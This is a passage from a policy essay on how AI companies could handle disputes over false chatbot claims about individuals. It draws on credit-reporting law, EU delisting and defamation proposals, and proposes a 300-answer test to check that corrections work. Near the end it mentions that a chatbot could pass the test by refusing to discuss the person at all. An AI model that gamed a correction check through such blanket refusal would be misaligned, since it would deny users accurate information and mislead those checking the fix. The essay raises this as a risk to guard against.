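Credit data also spread, but mostly among companies that the law can reach. Bureaus and furnishers also know where they sent an item. The developer of a downloadable model may know how many times people have downloaded it, but usually doesn't know who is running it now. Even if the developer publishes a corrected version, it can't make anyone switch to it.

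Old versions of a model can stay in use for years. Researchers were still running Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, in experiments published in 2026. Credit bureaus have to remove most negative items from a report after seven years, even if they are true, but a downloaded model has no such time limit.

Regulators can't recall the copies either. According to the IAPP article, the Hamburg regulator expected the EU's AI Act to close any gaps left by its reading of the GDPR, because the Act allows authorities to take an unlawful model off the market. That could stop a developer or website from offering the model, but it would not remove the model from the computers of people who already had it.

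The argument about whether weights can contain personal data matters most for these copies. If they can, a company that merely stores a downloaded model might have duties to the people whose data it contains. If Hamburg is right, the company has no duties until its system takes in or produces something about a person. Under either view, a company offering a chatbot built on the model can add its own filter or written correction. Nora would have to find each such company and ask, as she would with screening companies that had all bought the same faulty court record. She would have no practical remedy for a copy running privately on someone's laptop.

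### When the FCRA already applies

An AI system's output about a person may itself be a consumer report under the FCRA, and in that case no comparison is needed. The law covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. The reports must bear on matters such as a person's creditworthiness or character, and customers must use them, or be expected by the company to use them, for decisions about credit, insurance, employment and similar matters. The definition does not depend on whether a clerk or a model wrote the report.

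In October 2024 the CFPB issued guidance applying these rules to AI tools for employers. According to Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users*, the CFPB reasoned that a technology company that collects data on people to train an algorithm, then sells employers scores of their workers, could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information just as a background screening company does. An employer using such a score would need the worker's consent and would have to notify the worker before acting against them and again when it did. The CFPB also rejected an older FTC position that a company selling software for compiling reports was outside the law because the customer did the compiling.

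The CFPB withdrew this guidance, along with other documents, in May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the statute, so courts can still reach the same conclusion without the agency's support.

Two job applicants raised this question in a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, whose software evaluates candidates for large employers. They allege that the company compiles information about applicants and scores them without giving them the notices or the chance to dispute errors that the FCRA requires. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it works with information that applicants or its customers provide. Eightfold clearly expects employers to use its product for hiring, but it is harder to determine whether the company itself evaluates applicants or only supplies software that employers use to evaluate them.

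The FCRA is much less likely to cover general-purpose chatbots. Kuehn and colleagues explain that courts have long looked at whether the provider intended its information for a purpose the FCRA covers. An AI company can point to terms of use that prohibit using its chatbot for hiring decisions, even if some employers ignore them. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule under which the recipient's actual use would have been enough for the law to apply, whatever the provider intended, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

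So if an employer types Nora's name into an ordinary chatbot, the answer is probably not a consumer report, and she has no right under the FCRA to see or dispute it. A lender that did the same might have to tell her something about the answer. The *Duke Law Journal* note describes a provision of the 1970 law for lenders that refuse someone personal credit because of information from a source other than a credit bureau. If the person asks within 60 days, the lender must disclose the nature of that information. The lender would probably have to disclose a chatbot's claim that Nora had a fraud conviction, though it would not have to name the chatbot. The provision does not apply to employers or insurers.

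## A dispute procedure for AI output

In March 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT about a public figure he identifies only as R.R. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024), ChatGPT said R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, citing a made-up Reuters quote. The accusation is much like the one against Nora Ellwick, and it led Volokh to work out what an AI company should have to do when someone like R.R. complains.

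### Proposals and bills

In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh proposes what he calls notice and blocking. R.R. would tell the company that the quote does not appear in the publication ChatGPT named and that no record of a prosecution exists. An employee could confirm both with a couple of searches and add the claim to a list of blocked claims. Software would then check each answer against the list before the user saw it.

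Volokh accepts that such a filter would block some harmless sentences about R.R. and miss some reworded versions of the claim. He would require only reasonable steps, but a company that claimed even those were impossible would have to prove it. He makes an exception for allegations that a chatbot accurately repeats from a credible source. He is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate if the person disputes what the source reported.

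Defamation law would pressure companies to act on complaints. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh tentatively argues that a company may meet the actual malice standard if it was notified of a specific falsehood and refused to act. The scheme's main attraction is therefore that it needs no new law. But Nora would have to find the claim herself, and if the company ignored her, she would have to sue.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people in the United States should have a right to challenge decisions made using AI, such as university admissions decisions. They classify possible procedures along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains. One axis runs from rules, which fix details such as deadlines in advance, to standards, which establish only that people may contest a decision and leave the details to others. The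 other axis separates laws that regulate only the process from laws that also give people grounds on which to win.

In these terms the FCRA is a rule with substance, because a bureau has 30 days and must delete what it cannot verify. The GDPR's right to rectification also has substance but is closer to a standard. The drawback is that a company can largely decide for itself what would satisfy the person complaining, as OpenAI did in its correspondence with Lukasz Olejnik. Rules can fail too, as when GE Money Bank easily met its deadline by confirming a debt that had already been paid on the day the dispute arrived. A procedure for AI needs fixed deadlines and a measure of whether the correction worked.

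The state bills of 2026 offer little of this, because most protect the people who use chatbots. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes A5607, a bill introduced in October that would make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, but Nora is not the user in her case. Illinois's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) may come closer, because it would stop chatbot owners from disclaiming liability for false information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm. Its synopsis mentions harm to "any third party", though the phrase may cover only bodily harm. The main headings in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc) include age verification, content safety and data protection, but none covers correcting statements about people.

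### Google's delisting decisions

Google already judges large numbers of requests from individuals in Europe. Under a 2014 court ruling, people can ask a search engine to stop listing a page in results for their name if the information is inaccurate, irrelevant or excessive and the public has no stronger interest in it. The page stays online and still appears in other searches. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), written for Google, covers the requests the company received up to May 2019. About 503,000 requesters had asked Google to delist 3.2 million pages, and it agreed to delist 44.5% of them.

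In the first two months, a decision took a median of 85 days because reviewers were still working out what counted as inaccurate or excessive. From 2017 the median was six days, even though at least one person reviewed every request. Google's decisions since January 2016 depended heavily on who was asking:

| Requester | Share of pages | Delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Private individual | 84.3% | 46.5% |
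| Minor | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figure outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Politician or official | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Company | 2.2% | 0% |

At 15 minutes a page, about 70 full-time staff could have reviewed the usual 47,000 pages a month in European delisting requests. TransUnion had 171 people for 38 million disputed credit report lines. So careful human review is practical at the volume of European delisting, but not at that of American credit disputes.

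Google has since added software that, according to its *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, sorts the requests and may handle straightforward ones, while difficult cases go to senior staff and lawyers. Demand can still jump. According to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026), requests from Poland rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, and Google approved about half.

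These figures show that a company can decide quickly, but not whether it decided correctly. Google doesn't publish the disputed pages, since that would expose the people who asked. Delisting is also partly a way to make true information harder to find, so many of Google's decisions don't depend on accuracy. In its *Right to be Forgotten Overview*, Google admits that it is badly placed to judge whether a claim is true, because it can't call witnesses or take sworn evidence.

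### Looking up and reporting a claim

The procedure below draws on these proposals, the delisting record and five decades of credit disputes. Nobody has enacted or tested it as a whole, and its numbers are suggestions.

The procedure starts with access to the chatbot's claims. Congress gave Americans a free credit report every year because people can't dispute an error they have never seen. Nora would enter her name, town and profession on the AI company's website. The company would then ask its chatbot a standard set of questions, with web search on and off, and give her a list of the distinct claims and how often each appeared. As in a population audit, the questions should cover crime, debt and health for everyone, since few people choose to test these topics. Suppose 15 of 300 answers, or 5%, include the claim that Nora has a fraud conviction.

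This would be cheap. If an answer averages 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, 300 answers would cost $1.50, plus the price of the searches. But Nora would see only a sample of what the chatbot can generate about her, whereas a credit report shows her nearly everything in the file.

To file a dispute, Nora would write in her own words what is false and attach her evidence. Whoever decides the case must receive all of it. The credit bureaus' use of dispute codes is the clearest warning against passing on only a summary. She should not have to supply the prompt, which Meta's form asked for. The form should also catch simple mistakes while she is filling it in. Since 2016, Google has rejected 25.8% of delisting requests because of errors by the requester, such as an incomplete web address.

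A dispute procedure that is easy to use invites mass filing, and AI agents can now fill in millions of forms. Copyright removal requests show how large the volume can get. Google received more than 5 billion of them in 2025, including 3.2 billion from a single firm, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. TorrentFreak considers that firm fairly accurate, but other senders asked Google to remove Wikipedia entries and New York Times articles.

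The credit bureaus' record is a strong reason not to reject every dispute that looks like the work of a professional. When the bureaus relaxed their screens in 2022, they granted relief far more often. Bertram and colleagues provide similar evidence from Google. The thousand most frequent requesters, many of them law firms and reputation managers, made 16.3% of delisting requests but accounted for 23.4% of delistings. If both percentages are for the same thousand requesters, Google granted about 64% of their requests and 41% of everyone else's.

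An AI company has a better defence because it can test whether its own chatbot makes the disputed claim. If the claim doesn't appear in 300 answers, no employee needs to read a long file. The company can also merge all complaints about the same person, claim and product into one case, so a hundred copies take no more work than one. An agent could file for Nora if it disclosed its role and showed that she had given permission. The CFPB has added categories to its complaint form for this kind of disclosure.

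The company needs to check Nora's identity before showing her the list, since a stranger could otherwise use the service to compile accusations against her. The check also helps establish which Nora Ellwick is complaining. Google asks for a document that confirms the requester's identity but doesn't insist on government identification. An AI company could do the same and then delete the copy. If the document is unconvincing, the company should ask for another and explain why, and avoid responses like the postcard TransUnion sent Rebecca Sheppard.

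### Reproducing and tracing the claim

Next the company has to reproduce the output. A few answers without the claim don't show that Nora is wrong, because a claim that appears in 5% of answers is easy to miss. Staff should run both the question she reports and the standard set, and record how often the claim appears before changing anything. Without that figure, the company can't tell later whether a correction helped. The FTC's study used frozen credit reports for the same purpose.

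If none of the 300 answers contains the claim, the company should tell Nora and keep testing future models for it. A screenshot or stored conversation may still prove that the chatbot once generated the claim.

Staff would then check whether the claim came from a retrieved source. They can compare how often the chatbot makes the claim with web search on and off, and read any pages it cited. As with a mixed credit file, they must check whether each page is about this Nora as well as whether it is true, since a news report of the other Nora Ellwick's trial may be accurate.

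If the claim appears when search is off, the model's weights can produce it, and the company should not have to find a training document before it acts. This follows the fallback rule Andrews proposed in The Regulatory Review.

If a news site did name the wrong woman, Nora should decide whether the company tells the publisher. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reports that Google stopped listing the affected pages in its notices to publishers after a Swedish decision took effect in December 2023. A publisher that knows which article disappeared can often guess who complained, and may write about it.

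### A block while the company decides

The FCRA lets a bureau keep reporting a disputed item while it investigates, so Nora could lose a loan on day ten of a thirty-day investigation. For an AI claim, an interim block could start within two working days if the claim is a serious accusation and staff have reproduced it but found no source. The block would cover the claim that this Nora has a fraud conviction, but not her name, since blocking the name would also affect other people who share it.

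Blocking one claim is harder for a chatbot than for older software. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) mentions a German who won a defamation suit against Google after its autocomplete added "fraud" to his name. Autocomplete can leave that word out. But a chatbot can accuse Nora of fraud without using the word, by writing that she "served time for deceiving her clients", so the filter has to compare meanings, and it will sometimes be wrong.

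The procedure would be most likely to go wrong when people share a name. If a user asks about Nora Ellwick by name alone, the chatbot could answer that several people have that name and ask which one the user means. This avoids accusing the accountant and still lets a user who wants the convicted woman find her.

An interim block could help a politician hide a true story for a few weeks before an election. For public figures, the company could leave the claim up with a note that it is under dispute, unless staff can find no source for it. The block should expire after 30 days unless the company has upheld the dispute, so that a delayed review doesn't lead to permanent removal.

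### Who has to prove what

An employee who has read Nora's evidence and has the authority to order a correction should make the decision. Asking the chatbot whether Nora has a conviction would repeat the mistake TransUnion's clerks made in the *Cushman* case, when they went back to the source Cushman had disputed.

Nora can produce a clean record check from Ohio, but it doesn't prove that no court anywhere has ever convicted her. So a great deal depends on what happens when nobody can prove or disprove the claim. Existing systems differ:

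| System | Who must show what | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| FCRA dispute | The bureau must verify the item | The item goes |
| EU delisting for inaccuracy | The person must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate | The link stays unless a regulator or court orders its removal |
| EU right to object | The search engine must show compelling grounds for keeping the link | The link goes |
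| Notice and blocking | The company must act on claims that have no source | Claims from a credible source stay |

The second row comes from a 2022 judgment summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022). Two investment managers wanted Google to delist articles that they called inaccurate. The court held that they had to provide only the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and did not need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. Google did not have to search for facts itself. The third row applies when a person objects because of their particular situation. The European Data Protection Board's *Search engine delisting* (2026) explains that the presumption is then in the person's favour.

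*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* would always put the burden on the company that operates the AI. That works well for an invented claim. A real conviction leaves a court record, so if the company can't find one, the claim is probably false. Readers lose very little if the company removes it, even in the rare case where it is true, because an answer with no source gave them no good reason to believe it. For unsourced claims, the FCRA's rule seems right, and Nora should win without having to prove the claim false.

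The same rule would go too far for published reporting. If a newspaper has investigated an accountant and she denies the story, a company that had to verify it independently would usually give up and delete it. People with something to hide would quickly learn to dispute true stories. The European court's approach is better here. The person should have to provide reasonable evidence of the error, and without it the chatbot should attribute the allegation to the newspaper and mention the denial. The court also requires search engines that know of legal proceedings over a page's accuracy to warn users about them. The FCRA's hundred-word statement has a similar purpose, but it leaves the person to write the rebuttal.

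Some claims fall between these cases because they have a source, but one that nobody can check or hold to account, such as an anonymous forum post accusing Nora of stealing from a client. Volokh's exception covers only credible sources, so it would not apply to such a post. The company should drop the claim if it is about a private person. The decision is harder when the claim is about a politician, because anonymous accusations sometimes turn out to be true and important.

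Free speech law may limit how far an American statute could go. Volokh argues that AI output should have as much constitutional protection as The New York Times. If he is right, a law requiring companies to stop their systems from repeating claims the companies know are false would be fairly safe from challenge. A law requiring them to delete whatever they can't verify would be more vulnerable, especially for claims about public figures. Companies could avoid this problem by adopting a procedure voluntarily, but they could also abandon it.

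A dispute should not remove facts that are true but unwelcome. If the other Nora Ellwick files one, staff will find the court record and reject the dispute. European delisting sometimes hides old convictions that the law treats as spent, but that is a separate policy and doesn't belong in a procedure for correcting errors. People should be able to dispute an answer that mentions a conviction but leaves out the appeal that overturned it, because that answer is misleading.

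Some people will forge evidence. Bertram and colleagues describe a businessman convicted of benefit fraud who sent Google papers that appeared to confirm his acquittal. Google delisted 150 pages. When he later asked it to delist pages about a conviction for forging court documents, reviewers checked his papers again, found they were fake and restored everything. For a serious accusation, staff should confirm any court document with the court, and the company should be able to reverse any correction.

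### The lasting correction and the register behind it

If Nora wins, the company chooses how to correct the chatbot and is judged by the results. The experiments favour a written correction that the chatbot retrieves when someone asks about her, and a filter for answers that don't use retrieval. The company should also exclude any false article from its searches and from the training data for its next model. Model editing is risky at present because repeated edits can damage the model.

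The duty should fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company developed the model. It would correct its own product and forward the dispute to the developer, much as a credit bureau must forward a dispute to a furnisher within five business days. The tests are cheap, so a small company's main expense would be staff time. It could share reviewers with other companies or pay the developer to handle disputes. The rules could reasonably exempt small companies from running the access service but still require them to answer the disputes they receive. Exempting them from all duties would be a mistake, because a background check from a little-known recruitment product can keep Nora from getting a job as easily as one from ChatGPT.

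These corrections would have to be stored, and a list of people falsely accused of crimes is itself dangerous. Even the sentence "Nora Ellwick was not convicted of fraud" suggests that somebody thought she was. Removal systems can also reveal who made a request. Outside researchers identified who was behind 80 requests by studying 283 delisted media pages.

Users can often get a chatbot to repeat text it has retrieved, so the company should write each correction as if strangers will read it. Nora's correction could state that she is a forensic accountant in Dayton who has testified as an expert witness in fraud trials. That contradicts the false claim without repeating it. The filter needs the accusation itself, but it can run outside the model, where users can't query it. Few employees should have access to the register, and the company should record each time one opens an entry.

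Secrecy makes it harder to spread a correction. AI companies could pass Nora's correction on to one another, as furnishers send corrections to the national bureaus, but each transfer creates another copy of the accusation. She should be able to choose whether to file once and have her case shared or file with each company separately.

### The 300-answer test

A credit dispute ends when the bureau reports a result, but as Equifax's labels showed, that result can reveal little. After correcting a chatbot, the company should test the correction by asking the standard questions again in fresh conversations and collecting 300 answers. The correction has failed if any answer repeats the disputed claim.

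The arithmetic is simple. If the true false-statement rate is $F$ and the answers are independent, the chance that none of $n$ answers repeats the claim is

$$(1-F)^n$$

With $F$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, the chance of passing is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. A chatbot that still makes the claim in 1% or more of its answers would pass less than one time in twenty. So if none of the 300 answers repeats the claim, the rate for those questions is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

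The test is harder to pass than it may sound:

| True false-statement rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A correction that cut Nora's rate from 5% to 0.5% would be a real improvement, but it would fail the test nearly four times in five. The company might then be tempted to repeat the test until it passed by luck. It would have a 53% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. It should therefore retest only after changing something, and report failed tests too.

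A pass leaves several things untested. If the 300 answers come from ten questions asked 30 times each, the 1% limit applies to the average across those questions. For any single question, 30 clean answers rule out only rates above about 10%. The result also doesn't cover other languages, long conversations, or a request to draft a letter about Nora's "conviction", unless the set includes them. It doesn't cover different accusations either, and a chatbot that stops mentioning a conviction may start mentioning an arrest.

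The answers may not be fully independent either. If the company runs all 300 in one afternoon, the search engine may return the same pages each time, and a false article could reappear the following week. Spreading the runs over several days would help. The software that checks the answers can also miss a repeated error. If it detects only 87.5% of them, as Gemini did with the errors in Monperrus's biographies, the limit rises from about 1% to 1.1%.

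A chatbot could pass the test by refusing to discuss anyone called Nora Ellwick, so staff also need to check that it still gives true information about the accountant and still reports the other woman's conviction when a user clearly means her.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many people ask. If 1,000 users ask, a 1% rate would mean about ten false answers. For someone that many users ask about, the company could collect about 3,000 answers, which would lower the limit to 0.1%.

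### Telling people the result

The company would send Nora the decision, the reasons, and the rates before and after the correction within five business days of finishing its investigation, the same deadline the FCRA sets. If it refused her request, it would name the source it relied on so that she could challenge the publisher. It should not send form letters like those the credit bureaus sent in 2020 and 2021.

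People who already read the false claim are harder to reach. Under the FCRA, Nora can have a bureau notify employers who received her report in the past two years. An AI company that stores conversations could search for answers containing the claim and put a correction in the accounts of the users who received them. It should do this only if Nora agrees, since the correction would draw attention to a claim that some readers will have forgotten or never noticed. It should not tell her who asked about her. The correction would not reach people who had deleted their conversations or read the answer on someone else's screen.

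### New models and outside appeals

A new model can undo these corrections. Deleted items seldom returned to credit reports in the FTC's study, but there is no reason to expect AI corrections to last as well. The company should repeat the test for every correction before it releases a model and after changes such as compression. If a claim returns, the company should restore the block without making Nora file again, and it should tell her, as a bureau must tell a consumer when a deleted item returns.

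If a company received disputes as often as Google receives delisting requests, and upheld the same share, it would add about 250,000 corrections a year. Testing them all would take 75 million answers and cost roughly $376,000 at the price assumed earlier. A large developer could easily afford that for each release, and a small one would have far fewer corrections to test.

The last step is an appeal to somebody outside the company. In Europe, someone whose request Google refuses can ask a data protection regulator to review the decision. The Court of Justice treats access to a regulator or court as essential when the evidence isn't clear enough for the search engine to decide. But Max Schrems's and Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaints show that a right to appeal can be of little use without a deadline. A reviewer should have perhaps 60 days to decide, and the power to order a correction and a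 new test.

The United States has no obvious body for this. The FTC or state attorneys general could take the role, or companies could pay for an independent panel whose members they don't choose. Credit reporting shows the risk of relying on one federal agency, since Experian's relief rate collapsed in the year the CFPB pulled back. People should therefore also be able to sue for damages fixed by law if a company ignores a decision in their favour. But under the Supreme Court's *Ramirez* ruling, Nora might not be able to claim those damages in federal court unless somebody had read the false statement.

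Appeals should be open to both sides. Google lets website owners ask it to reconsider a delisting. A newspaper whose accurate report has disappeared from a chatbot's answers should have the same chance, and so should the people who share Nora's name. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and calls for group rights to contest AI systems. A group appeal could suit people who share names with criminals, because the same weakness in the system affects them all.

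The reviewer should also publish how many disputes each company received and upheld, how long the disputes took, how many tests the company failed and how many claims returned. Because the credit bureaus have used inconsistent labels for closed disputes, the reviewer should define these terms itself and check a random sample of closed cases against the original evidence.
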